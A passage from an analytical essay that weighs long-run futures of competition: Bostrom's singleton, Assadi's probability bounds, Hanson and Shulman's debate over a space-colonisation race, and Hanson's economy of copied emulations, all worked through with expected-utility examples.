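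He concludes that only a singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a shared moral code that enforced itself. A singleton has no outside competitors, so nobody can overtake it while it protects a less productive way of life.

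A singleton might even emerge from a general war. If advanced minds could commit themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might negotiate a place in the winning coalition and be safe from then on. Bostrom regards this as a destructive and dangerous way to reach a global order that people could create directly.

The argument assumes that eudaemonic agents are at a disadvantage, which some writers dispute. *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik, 2013) discusses AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's reply that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources first as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Both can compete equally hard and use the resources for their own goals later. On this view, selection eliminates impatient agents, whether they are kind or selfish.

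Tomasik finds it plausible that some altruism would survive in this way, but he expects it to remain a minority value. Corporations and states can plan strategically too, and an egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason as any altruist to care about the distant future. Patience helps eudaemonic agents only if the competition eventually ends. If they have to forever postpone everything they enjoy, the result is the joyless world they hoped to avoid.

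### What a possibility can support

Bostrom says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution is heading towards either scenario by default. He concludes that if it is, only a singleton can prevent that outcome. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, he has described what can happen but left open how likely it is.

Let d be the probability that uncontrolled competition ends in one of his dystopias, and t the probability that a singleton becomes a permanent tyranny. If both disasters score 0 and every other outcome scores 100, a singleton has the higher expected utility whenever t is smaller than d. Risk analysis and utility maximisation agree here because there are only two scores, but neither can be used to choose between competition and a singleton until someone estimates d and t. Showing that a dystopia is "possible" is not enough, because that is true whether d is 0.1% or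 90%. Setting d at 50% out of ignorance does not help either, because the same reasoning would set t at 50%.

A bare possibility is still enough for Bostrom's stated aim of undermining confidence in the Panglossian view. It can also justify cheap, reversible measures, such as research into how large d is. It cannot justify creating a singleton now, and Bostrom does not claim that it does. He closes by cautioning that even if a singleton is the only way to avoid ultimate catastrophe, which policies make sense today is a separate question, because a singleton could raise the risk of a permanent, oppressive global regime.

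Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because emulations could evolve so quickly that competition would change the decision makers' preferences before the evidence arrived.

### The most resources, or merely some

Bostrom says the goal is to maximise the total resources of eudaemonic agents, "or at any rate to prevent this quantity from falling to zero". He may mean the second aim only as a fallback in case the first is too ambitious. But a policy that is better for one aim can be worse for the other, and he does not say which should then take priority.

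Suppose one policy has a 90% chance of giving eudaemonic agents 60 units of resources and a 10% chance of giving them nothing, while another guarantees them 20 units. The first policy yields 54 units on average, so someone who maximises expected resources should choose it, but someone whose priority is to keep the amount above zero should choose the second. That would remain the right choice for the second person even if the first policy's chance of yielding nothing were one in a million, or if the second policy guaranteed only one unit.

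Ordinary risk aversion does not explain refusing the gamble. A cautious judge who values each quantity at its square root would still prefer the gamble, scoring it at about 7.0 and the certain 20 at about 4.5. A judge who otherwise counts resources at face value would prefer the certain 20 only if ending with no eudaemonic life carried a penalty of more than 340 units, which is more than five times the best possible result.

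The fallback also fits badly with what Bostrom says about a shrinking share. Eudaemonic agents who held one unit of resources out of a million would satisfy it, although he calls that kind of outcome a disaster. Because the stated goal counts only resources, it could also be met under a global tyranny, the danger he warns about at the end, which might leave its subjects plenty of them.

### Three conditions and a lower bound

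Assadi offers a way to quantify part of the problem, using his three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: world government, strong coordination and a strong defensive advantage.

A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Existing international bodies are too weak to count as one. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help from a country that tries to build nuclear weapons but cannot use force. Assadi thinks states might gradually give such bodies more power, or one country might conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar leap by a country that already had 15% might take it to 95%. A world government would also have to last, and even a million years is a tiny fraction of the time in which the Earth can still support life.

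Strong coordination can work without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and enforced these rules themselves. States find this harder because they often can't trust one another's promises. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory 60–40 and avoid the damage of a war, but the stronger country might use its gains to demand the rest.

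Some writers hope that machines will one day enforce such bargains. Assadi is wary of assuming that technology will favour honesty over deception. He cites a 2015 contest to write dishonest code that looked honest to expert readers. Entrants had to write a program to verify nuclear disarmament, and the winning entry could accept an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead.

A community with a strong defensive advantage could ignore its competitors. Some foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Assadi differs from Bostrom here because a world of secure, independent communities has no singleton. A singleton can be a stable alliance, though, so it covers much of what Assadi means by strong coordination. Secure borders would protect eudaemonic agents from extinction, but their share could still shrink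 if their neighbours expanded into unclaimed territory.

If competition always prevails when all three conditions are absent, then:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi does not argue for particular numbers. Suppose the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Their product is 0.15, so the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 15%. If there is also a 20% chance that humanity goes extinct first, that minimum falls to 80% of 15%, or 12%.

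The 15% figure is a lower bound because a world government could exist and still fail to control competition. In this example, there is a 40% chance of a world government. If a quarter of such governments failed and nothing else then restrained competition, the figure would rise to 25%.

Assadi concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future takes a specific set of highly confident beliefs. Sceptics need a little less confidence than that suggests. Confidence of 80% is not extreme, yet holding it at each of the three stages gives a lower bound of 0.8%. However, the later probabilities assume the earlier conditions have already failed. If states never formed a world government because they distrusted one another, strong coordination is less likely too. The estimates also depend heavily on technology that nobody has seen. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that defence is about 80% likely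 to have the advantage in space, and using that guess for the last stage lowers the 15% to 6%.

### Why the number is not a measure of harm

The 12% chance of an evolutionary future doesn't measure how good or bad that future would be, because an evolutionary future is defined without reference to value. Suppose the best future is worth 100 and an evolutionary one is worth v. The 12% chance then reduces expected utility by 0.12 × (100 − v), compared with the same chance of the best future. The loss is 1.2 if v is 90 and 10.8 if v is 10. In a risk analysis with the catastrophe threshold at 50, the full 12% counts as catastrophic risk if v is 10, and none of it does if v is 90.

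The remaining probability does not measure success either, because it includes extinction and every future that a ruler chose but the inhabitants hate. Tomasik warns that ending Darwinian competition might not end suffering. A unified civilisation could run vast simulations of life in the wild, or use learning programs that suffer when they make mistakes. He would still be more hopeful about a future without such competition, because it would have fewer damaging conflicts.

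### Tyranny and decay

Dafoe uses the term *value erosion* for cases in which competition destroys much of the future's potential value. Assadi measures the problem's tractability, meaning how much people can do about it, by how far a reasonable effort at prevention would reduce the probability of value erosion. If an effort reduced the probability from 15% to 14%, tractability would be one percentage point.

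He expects the figure to be low. Value erosion is most worrying if decision makers have little influence over the course of history, but in that case they probably have little influence over value erosion either. There may be exceptions, because a few moments could matter much more than the rest. Bostrom suggests that a series of cataclysms might quickly move governments towards a unified world order, and the people who wrote its constitution could have unusual power.

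The effort could also make a worse outcome more likely. Suppose it moves five percentage points of probability from an evolutionary future worth 40 to a good future worth 100. That raises expected utility by 3. The gain disappears if the same effort also moves three percentage points from the good future to a tyranny worth 0.

A global tyranny might be unusually hard to end. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that the rulers of a global totalitarian state would see no better way of life elsewhere and would have no rival to keep up with. They could let science and the economy stagnate, which might even make their rule more secure. Bostrom's case for a singleton relies on the same lack of competitors, which would allow a good world order to protect art and leisure.

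Hanson sees a different danger in the lack of competition. Assadi reports his observation that organisms age and that firms, legal systems and software also seem to "rot". Competition replaces a decaying firm with a healthier one, but a decaying world government would have no competitor to replace it. This partly offsets Caplan's fear, since a tyranny that rots may eventually fall. The same decay would threaten a benevolent singleton, which would have to stay in good condition forever to keep competition from returning.

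Assadi therefore urges careful thought before anyone tries to create a world government, and suggests that promoting coordination among many powers may be more promising.

### Moloch and the Gardener

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) takes a much more alarmed view of competition. The essay describes "multipolar traps", in which competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something else they value, and uses Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, as a symbol for the problem. The ten firms that each adopted a harmful practice were in such a trap.

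Alexander considers authoritarian rule as a way out but thinks that a society that restrained itself would probably lose to foreign societies that did not. Bostrom rejects local solutions for the same reason. Alexander puts his hope in a "Gardener", a superintelligent AI that would pursue human values and permanently end the competition.

In his reply, *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that this line of thought can lead to "quite gloomy assessments" of how the world must always work. He quotes Alexander's example of coffee plantations that discover a pesticide that raises yields but makes customers sick. The customers don't know about it and the government hasn't yet regulated it, so Alexander expects the plantations to use it. The example depends on that ignorance lasting. Customers who fall ill have a reason to find out why, and a government can then ban the pesticide for every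 plantation at once. Bostrom's outsourcing scenario is more troubling in this respect, because minds that had lost consciousness would not suffer and so would have no suffering to report.

Carlsmith also argues that the essay does not adequately distinguish between two problems. The first is like an arms race, in which both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons, so a treaty they can trust would solve it. The second is that some agents, which he calls "locusts", might value growth or conquest for its own sake. No treaty can satisfy them, because they already want what everyone else is trying to avoid. Agents with good values could also lose because they refuse to lie, or because they have to protect fragile human beings.

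The distinction affects how much power a Gardener would need. Willing parties can end an arms race by coordinating, but to stop locusts, other agents would have to prevent them from arising or becoming powerful. Carlsmith finds that degree of control frightening, though he thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of it. He also allows that a world of locusts might be tolerable, since agents that build spaceships have to be intelligent and may well be conscious.

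How much risk a Gardener is worth depends on how bad competition would be. Suppose a Gardener produces a future worth 100 if it works and 0 if it fails, while continued competition leads to a future worth v. Expected utility favours the attempt if the percentage chance of success is greater than v, so a 10% chance is enough if v is 5 but not if v is 60. With the catastrophe threshold at 50, a strict risk analysis reverses its advice when v crosses 50, as it did in the coordination example, but the effect here is extreme. The analyst would accept a Gardener with a 1% chance of success if v is 49, but refuse one with a 99% chance if v is 51.

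## A race to colonise space

The decision about a Gardener depended on v, the value of a world in which competition continues. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) tried to work out what such a world would physically be like during the settlement of other stars. He argued that selection would favour colonists who devoted nearly all their resources to speed. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run future, replied in 2012 that colonists with good values could keep pace and later use the territory they won for worthwhile lives. On the bleakest reading of Hanson's title, v is close to 0, whereas on Shulman's view it could be half the value of the best future available.

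### Why the fastest colonists hold the frontier

Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed is any craft that can land at an oasis, turn the local materials into an industrial economy and launch more seeds. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later chapter, suggests that a seed might be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship. Nobody could enforce a claim to an empty oasis against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, so the first seed to land keeps it.

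At an uncontested frontier, the number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources that the colony has built up for launching, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. R grows the longer the colony waits, and A grows with the distance the seeds travel.

If x is the distance from one colony to the next and T is the time from one landing to the next, the frontier advances at a speed of x/T. Colonists can choose how long to wait, how far and how fast their seeds fly, and how well to protect them. According to Hanson's leading-edge condition, the colonists at the very front are those whose choices

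maximise x / T, subject to G ≥ 1

The constraint is that at least one successor must survive on average, or the lineage dies out. Hanson shows that in a stable race this average is exactly one. A lineage with a higher average could launch earlier or send its seeds further, accept the extra losses and pull ahead. Its descendants would then form the new front, and they would have the same incentive until no surplus was left.

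Suppose a colony needs 50 years to prepare 1,024 seeds, which fly at half the speed of light, and half of the surviving seeds fail in each light-year of travel. If the seeds stop after 5 light-years, 32 of them arrive and a generation takes 60 years. If they fly 10 light-years, only one arrives and a generation takes 70 years. The first lineage multiplies 32-fold every generation, while the second does not multiply at all. But after 10,000 years the second is about 1,430 light-years from home and the first is only about 830, so the second has taken everything in between despite losing 1,023 of every 1,024 seeds.

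By the same logic, colonists would be willing to spend enormous resources to protect a seed. If they have to launch a trillion seeds for one to survive, halving the danger per light-year cuts the number needed to a million, because the chance of surviving the whole trip becomes the square root of what it was. Each protected seed is then worth a million unprotected ones. Halving the danger again cuts the number needed to a thousand.

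When the danger per light-year is constant, colonists at the front wait until growth at their oasis starts to slow, because until then they gain more than they lose by waiting. Hanson infers that people who wanted their descendants to win the race would stay in the solar system until its economic growth slowed.

### What the race leaves behind

Hanson compares the colonists to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks mostly untouched, because colonists at the front take only resources that support rapid growth. Those who fall behind inherit the same priorities, so they abandon a poor site to chase the front instead of developing it.

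In his model, colonists therefore leave many resources unused. He wanted to explain why the sky looks so empty if aliens have ever colonised it. He cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that matter near each star intercepts less than 1% of its light. He argues that a wave of colonists could have passed through long ago and left this light unused, because collecting most of a star's light takes too long to be worthwhile.

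The later chapter is more hopeful about the regions behind the front. Colonists who occasionally leave a few people behind to settle permanently can stay competitive for a long time, because selection works only weakly against this habit. A few settlers could in time refill most of the surrounding oases, which Hanson says would change those regions "from dead and empty to lively and full". Who these settlers were would depend on arbitrary details of the first colonists' behaviour.

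### The assumptions behind the race

The model assumes that nothing travels faster than light, and that technology has stopped improving and is available to everyone. It also assumes that each oasis has a limited stock of quickly usable resources, and that neighbouring oases gain little from joint development. Seeds in the model cannot cross vast distances in a single voyage, so expansion takes many short hops, and selection acts over many generations.

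The social assumptions are at least as important. Colonists must differ in what they want, pass their aims on to their descendants and be free to act on them. There must also be no aliens close enough to interfere and no singleton controlling the expansion. Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that the model's combined assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. That estimate alone implies only that the model will describe at least 0.25% of them in expectation.

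It may be possible to prevent such a race only for a short time. While the home system is still growing or its technology is improving quickly, later and richer expeditions can overtake anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth and invention slow, later expeditions can no longer catch the leaders, and threats or rewards from home have little effect on them. A risk analysis would therefore have to treat the first uncontrolled departure as the critical event, even though the damage might take a million years to appear.

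Hanson neither praises nor condemns this future. He says his reaction must depend on the other realistic options, which is close to Kaplan and Garrick's view that no risk is acceptable in isolation. He also thinks that hard-pressed colonists could still find value and happiness, as people living at subsistence have done through most of history.

### Racing first and living later

Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and they create much less welfare, or even create suffering. In his scenario, the Eudaimonians race almost as hard as the Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then use their resources to create good lives.

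Carrying instructions to create welfare later would barely slow the Eudaimonians' probes. A self-replicating probe must already carry enormous amounts of technical and astronomical data, so these instructions might add one part in a billion to its memory. The rest of the probe is far heavier than its memory, and Shulman guesses that the extra load might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, or less than four light-days. Chance factors such as collisions and uneven distances between stars would matter much more.

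The race has to end because space is expanding, which carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) puts the limit at roughly 15 billion light-years, even for a traveller moving at the speed of light. In an infinite universe that wasn't expanding, even the Eudaimonians' small handicap would eventually be fatal, because after a trillion trillion light-years they would be a trillion light-years behind and the Locusts could surround them.

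Tomasik links Shulman's reply to Christiano's argument about patient altruists. That argument helps eudaemonic agents only if the competition eventually ends, as it would in a finite universe. A finite universe also reduces waste towards the end, because eudaemonic agents burn resources only to win more and have no reason to burn the last oases when nothing is left to win.

Hanson accepted part of this, replying that colonists who controlled a large share of the initial frontier could control a large share of whatever survived the race if they competed as aggressively as the rest and turned to other uses only when an oasis was too far behind to matter. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience.

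### Losing half the universe

Shulman says that if the two civilisations split the reachable universe evenly and waste nothing, the result could be half as good as one in which the Eudaimonians had everything. If that monopoly is worth 100, v is 50. In the earlier example of states choosing whether to push for coordination, the expected utility was 0.8v + 10 for leaving competition alone and 0.3v + 40 for pushing. The table applies the invented probabilities from that example to several results of the race.

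| Result of the race | v | Left alone | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locusts take everything and create nothing of value | 0 | 10 | **40** |
| Even split, with 40% of all resources burned | 30 | 34 | **49** |
| Even split, with no waste | 50 | 50 | **55** |
| Even split, with no waste, if value grows as the square root of resources | 71 | **66.8** | 61.3 |

Shulman's reply leaves coordination ahead in the third row, but cuts its lead from 30 points to 5. The prospect of losing only part of the future to the Locusts can therefore still justify a push for coordination, but with much less risk of tyranny. If the push moved another six percentage points from the chosen good future to tyranny, coordination would score 49, below competition. If the Locusts were going to take everything, the shift would have to be more than 30 percentage points to have the same effect.

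With the catastrophe threshold at 50, an even split is exactly the point at which the recommendation from the strict form of risk analysis changes. If a race used up just 1% of the resources, the recommendation would switch to coordination.

The last row drops the assumption that doubling the resources always doubles the value. People who think a few thousand flourishing galaxies would be nearly as good as a few billion should regard losing half of them as a small loss. But the figure of 50 is based on a value of zero for the Locusts' half. If the Locusts' half contained half as much suffering as the other half contained welfare, the total would be 25.

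An even split also requires the groups to start with equal resources. Sandberg finds that when one group has more and each can see what the other is doing, the richer group wins everything. It can match the poorer group's probes target for target and use the surplus to make its own faster. The poorer group's best hope is surprise, either by launching early in secret or by concentrating on a few targets. So the Eudaimonians might get nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on their wealth when the race begins.

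### How much a race would burn

Hanson does not estimate in either account what fraction of all resources the race would consume. A star shines for billions of years, so colonists who used all of its light for a few thousand years and then moved on would consume less than a millionth of its lifetime output.

Putting more resources into speed soon brings little benefit. In Sandberg's calculation, colonists turn a fraction f of their resources into probes and convert the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. The probes then travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. Raising the energy share from 50% to 90% increases their speed from 87% to 99.5% of light speed, which shortens a journey of 100,000 light-years by about 15,000 years. Raising the share from 90% to 99% saves only about 500 more years and leaves a tenth as many probes.

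A lead of 500 years would still be worth having if the first to arrive kept everything. But the speed of probes is limited, because at high enough speeds a collision with a grain of dust destroys them. Sandberg notes that once both sides reach the highest speed their probes can survive, neither gains from spending more on speed.

Long voyages would also weaken selection. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*, write that a civilisation that already spans the stars could launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe relatively easily. A small fraction of one solar system's resources could send probes to every reachable galaxy, and each arrival could repeat the process for the stars around it. This would take very few generations, rather than the many that Hanson's selection effect needs. Sandberg cautions that the plan was not designed for speed, so rivals might behave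 differently.

More recent online discussion has also suggested that rivals who can't outrun one another may send more ships instead. In one simple model, two groups each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of equal size, which they divide in proportion to the resources each spends. If both spend an amount c, a little extra spending raises a group's share by 1/(4c) per unit spent. Spending more is worthwhile until c reaches a quarter of a galaxy, so together they use up half of their original galaxy and end with one and a half galaxies instead of two. With ten equal groups, they use up 90% of the original galaxy.

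The model assumes that using more resources always brings more territory. Sceptics in the same discussion think that a tiny share of resources would be enough to send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed, and that using more would then achieve little. One of them once thought Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement would squander most of the galaxy's resources. After looking into it, he lowered that probability to about 30%, and he thinks there are no strong arguments either way.

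A treaty dividing the territory in advance could prevent such waste. The Eudaimonians could make one even with a machine that wanted to fill its galaxies with paperclips, but not with Locusts. Carlsmith's example is burning an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. This would appal anyone who wanted to use the galaxy, but it is what a Locust wants.

Rivals would at least have some time to reach agreements. Sandberg calculates that, over a billion light-years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises travel speed by one part in a billion. Rational rivals might therefore all stay at home until their technology stopped improving, although a weaker group would still be tempted to slip away early.

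### War, mutation and suffering

Shulman's Eudaimonians have to hold their territory after winning it. If attackers could easily seize a developed oasis, its owners might have to put all their resources into weapons and never start the good lives they had postponed.

Hanson expects oases to be easy to defend. An invader must carry its forces across interstellar space, while the defender has the resources of a whole oasis, so conquest uses more resources than it gains. Sandberg adds that defenders could destroy their own resources before an invader took them, leaving the invader with a net loss. This would deter only invaders who want the resources. Hanson also concedes that long-distance weapons might be practical, and that they could destroy an oasis even if they could not capture it.

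Carlsmith is surprised by how confident many people are that defence would have the advantage in space. The commenter who put the chance of this at 80% concluded that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. In terms of expected utility, a 20% chance of losing everything and a certain loss of a fifth are equally bad. In a risk analysis with its threshold at 50, only the first carries a risk of catastrophe, of 20%.

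The Eudaimonians could also lose through mutation. Among many copies, one probe might lose its instructions to create welfare and become slightly faster. In a race lasting many generations, its descendants could take over the front. Shulman replies that probes could check their copies for errors, as the owners of Bostrom's emulations could, so significant mutations would be far rarer than in living things. A faster mutant would also have little time to spread in a race with only a few long hops.

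One critic asked whether the probes themselves might suffer. An efficient probe might use something like pain to register that it was running out of energy, so each failure could resemble death by starvation. Hanson's leading-edge condition worsens this worry, because if only one seed in a trillion survives, almost every seed fails. Shulman answered that probes consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, so the minds that colonists deliberately created later would greatly outweigh them. The critic largely accepted this, provided the colonists did create good lives for their own sake.

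Tomasik generally distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change because it is often easy to construct convincing ones for opposite conclusions. The colonisation debate is a fair example. Hanson and Shulman start from much the same physics, but they reach conclusions as different as ruin and half a universe because they make different assumptions about patience, distance and defence. Nobody can yet test those assumptions.

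### The repeated gamble

Competition also selects for attitudes to risk. Suppose that in each generation a lineage either grows to 1.6 times its size or shrinks to half, with equal probability. The average of 1.6 and 0.5 is 1.05, so its expected size grows by 5% a generation and after 100 generations is about 131 times the original. But a typical history has 50 good generations and 50 bad ones. Each pair multiplies the lineage by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so after 50 pairs it is about 0.000014 times its original size.

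A few extraordinary histories make the expected size so large. The lineage needs at least 60 good generations out of 100 to end up larger than it began, which has a less than 3% chance of happening. It reaches 131 times its original size in only about one history in 300.

The lineage fares much better if it has many colonies and each has its own luck. Of a million colonies, about half do well in any generation and leave 800,000 successors between them, while the other half leave 250,000. Chance barely changes the total of 1,050,000, so the lineage grows by very nearly 5% in every generation and reaches about 131 times its original size after 100 generations. If one event decides the fate of every colony at once, good and bad luck can't average out across colonies, and the lineage almost certainly dwindles.

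| Strategy over 100 generations | Mean size | Median size |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 1% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Gamble, with separate luck for each colony | 131 | about 131 |
| Gamble, with the same luck for every colony | 131 | 0.000014 |

In his post *Evolved Desires*, Hanson therefore expects selection to produce creatures that are indifferent to contests within their own lineage, mildly worried about something like a car accident, and terrified of a global catastrophe. For the same reason, his model treats colonists as neutral towards the loss of individual seeds. He admits that this assumption is doubtful for risks that strike a whole region, such as a gamma-ray burst or a collision with a rival wave of colonists.

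Colonists who have fallen behind may even seek risk. They would give up a moderate speed to gamble on going either much faster or much slower, because only a very lucky seed can return to the front. Arzac's investors also sought risk when their wealth was below the level they needed to survive.

### Linear or logarithmic preferences

For risks that a whole lineage shares, Hanson claims that selection robustly favours logarithmic preferences. A creature with such preferences values every doubling of its lineage equally, whether from one to two or from a million to two million, so a halving cancels a doubling. It refuses the gamble above because 1.6 × 0.5 is less than 1. It would also refuse any chance of extinction, however small, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

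Shulman disagreed, because he expected the winners to have nearly linear preferences and so to value a 1% chance of controlling everything about as much as a certain 1% share. He pointed out that the main proof for logarithmic preferences assumes infinitely many gambles, over which even a small risk of extinction becomes a certainty, whereas colonisation offers a finite number of gambles and a finite prize.

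Hanson replied that a large but finite number of periods is enough. A lineage's final size is the product of its growth in many short periods. He argued that, for a wide range of final goals, the best attitude to risk in each period approaches logarithmic utility as the number of periods grows.

The programmer Wei Dai answered with a counterexample. In each of 3,000 periods, a creature can either have 100 offspring or take an even chance of having 1 or 1,000, and all who gamble in the same period get the same result. A creature with logarithmic preferences would choose the 100, because the gamble is typically equivalent to only about 32 offspring a period (the square root of 1 × 1,000). But the gamble produces 500.5 offspring on average, so gambling every time maximises the expected final population, however many periods there are.

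Wei Dai is right that when the periods are independent, the expected value of the product equals the product of the expected values, so linear preferences about the end remain linear in every period. Hanson answered that one can split any risk into a shared part and a separate part, and that models with fully shared risk are the natural way to study the shared part. That defends his choice of model, but it doesn't show that the claim holds for linear goals. The claim does hold as one about frequency, because the cautious lineage ends up larger in nearly every history. Wei Dai agreed that selection favours logarithmic preferences in this sense.

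He also doubted that evolution selects utility functions at all. Real risks are partly shared, to varying degrees, so evolution may instead produce habits that handle each kind of risk well.

A finite universe brings the two sides closer together. If no lineage can use more than 1,000 times its original resources, any larger final size counts as 1,000, and the mean result of the gamble with shared luck falls from 131 to about 1.9. This is less than the 2.7 from steady growth. Even a creature with linear preferences about final size should now prefer steady growth to gambling every time, because the limit removes the enormous wins that made the gamble attractive.

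Even under selection, some reckless lineages can still end up the largest. If 1,000 cautious lineages each grew by 1% a generation and 1,000 reckless ones each took the gamble independently, about 18 of the reckless lineages would be larger than every cautious one after 100 generations. More than 900 of the reckless lineages would have shrunk. An observer who looked only at the largest lineages would conclude that recklessness was the better strategy.

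The disagreement matters most for a single decisive gamble. Shulman's example is a lineage that could destroy all other life in the solar system before any colonists escaped, and so gain nearly everything. Suppose 100 equal lineages could share the future peacefully, but one of them could start such a war, with a 2% chance of winning and a 98% chance of dying out. If its preferences are linear, it attacks, because a 2% chance of nearly everything is worth more to it than a certain 1% share. A lineage with logarithmic preferences would keep the peace even if its chance of victory were 99%. Hanson doubts that selection could have produced a special attitude to the last such war, since no lineage would have been through earlier last wars and adapted to them. However, a lineage that could reason about the end of the race might work out that this gamble would never be repeated.

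## An economy of copied workers

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) applied the same kind of reasoning to a future, perhaps a century away, in which emulations do almost all the world's work. Competition makes most of them work long hours for very low pay, yet Hanson expects them to find their lives worth living. That makes this future harder to judge than a galaxy of abandoned oases or Bostrom's economy of unconscious modules.

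### Why wages fall

With emulations, an employer who needed a thousand programmers could train one excellent programmer and make 999 copies, each with the same skills and memories, instead of finding a thousand people. More copies would be worth making as long as each earned more than it cost to run. As the number of workers grew, each extra one would add less to output, and wages would fall towards the cost of the hardware.

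Suppose the hardware to run an emulation costs 1 a day, and that when n emulations are working, one more adds output worth 100/√n a day. When there are 100, another adds 10, ten times the cost of its hardware. Copying continues until there are 10,000, when another would add only 1. If the price of hardware then halves, copying resumes until there are 40,000 workers and the wage is 0.5. Cheaper hardware leads to more workers, each still earning only enough to keep running.

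Workers could not prevent this by refusing to make copies at such low wages, because employers would copy someone else. Hanson thinks about 1,000 scanned people competing for jobs, and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, would be enough to bring almost all wages within roughly a factor of four of the cost of running a copy. Exceptional talent would earn little extra because it would no longer be scarce. Most wages would go to copies of the 1,000 or so most productive people.

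In the example, a minimum wage of 2 would stop the copying at 2,500 workers. Hanson says strong global coordination could limit copying, but it would need a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage.

Hanson assumes that emulations arrive when other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability. Alexander questioned this in his review of the book, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Engineers built cars without imitating muscle and aeroplanes without flapping wings, so he expected them to build intelligent machines before they could copy a brain. AI progress since then has strengthened his objection. But the wage argument does not depend on brain scans, because any software worker that was cheap to copy would push wages down. Hanson claimed only that his analysis would usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10% overall.

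### Working lives

A typical emulation in Hanson's account runs about 1,000 times faster than a human brain. It has a subjective age of 50 or more, when productivity peaks, and works perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. It spends most of its time in virtual reality, where comfort and beauty cost little, and it need not suffer hunger, sickness or dirt. The era might last a year or two of calendar time, which its inhabitants would experience as a thousand years or more.

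Short-lived copies would do most of the work. An emulation would copy itself at the start of the working day, and the copy would end or retire by the close of the day. Hanson estimates that this would cut costs by a factor of two or three. He expects emulations to see a copy's end as a part of their lives they chose not to remember, rather than as a death. Alexander points out that not everyone would have to agree, because people horrified by the idea would not volunteer and all the copies would come from those who didn't mind.

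In one arrangement Alexander describes, the original takes a holiday every day. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, although 99.9% of the emulations are at work at any moment.

After a few subjective centuries, an emulation's mind would become too inflexible to compete with younger ones, but it could retire cheaply by running slowly. Alexander supposes that a year at normal speed costs $100. A year at a thousandth of that speed would then cost 10 cents, which $10 earns each year at 1% interest. The retiree could live on $10 indefinitely, but would experience only about one week every 20 years.

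Biological humans would lose their jobs but might keep their property. Their share of the world's wealth would fall, but the economy might double every month, so they could still become very rich.

### Hanson's own evaluation

In the book's chapter *Choices*, Hanson says that whether this world would be good or bad depends on the criteria used to judge it. Some people care little about anything beyond the near future, so the era does not matter to them. Others care mainly about the very distant future and would judge the era by what it led to, which he does not try to predict.

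Hanson says that people usually judge distant futures by how warm and moral the inhabitants are, and that the emulations' world does well on this test. He thinks it also does well by the utilitarian standard of how many creatures find their lives worth living, because productive people are happier. But this standard ignores how happy each creature is. The evidence linking productivity to happiness comes from workers who can usually leave a job they hate, so the link may not hold for copies whose employers control everything around them.

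Hanson accepts that readers who reject this world may be true to their own values, but he asks them first to try hard to see it as its inhabitants would.

### Would employers want docile workers?

In Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, argues that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who have little personal life and never complain. If so, Hanson's chapters on love, religion and politics among emulations would be mostly wrong.

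In a later post, Caplan (2016) argues that most emulations would effectively be slaves. Most humans would feel little sympathy for them, so the law would not protect them. The people who made the copies would choose docile personalities and could threaten any copy that fell short with terrible pain.

Threats often fail with human slaves because the owner does not know what each one can do. As Caplan explains in *The Age of Em* (Bet On It), an owner who killed everyone below the 90th percentile of output would kill 90% of the workforce. Copying removes much of this difficulty because an owner could push a few dozen copies of a worker to their limit and then demand the same output from the rest.

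In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that he never claimed no emulation would be a slave, but that most people in history were not slaves, even when competition was strong. Threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical work. He thinks the few hundred most productive people alive today are the best guide to emulations, and that nobody believes torture would improve their work. The book adds that low wages remove most of the profit from slavery. In the example above, a free worker earns 1 a day and a slave costs 1 a day to run, so an owner saves nothing.

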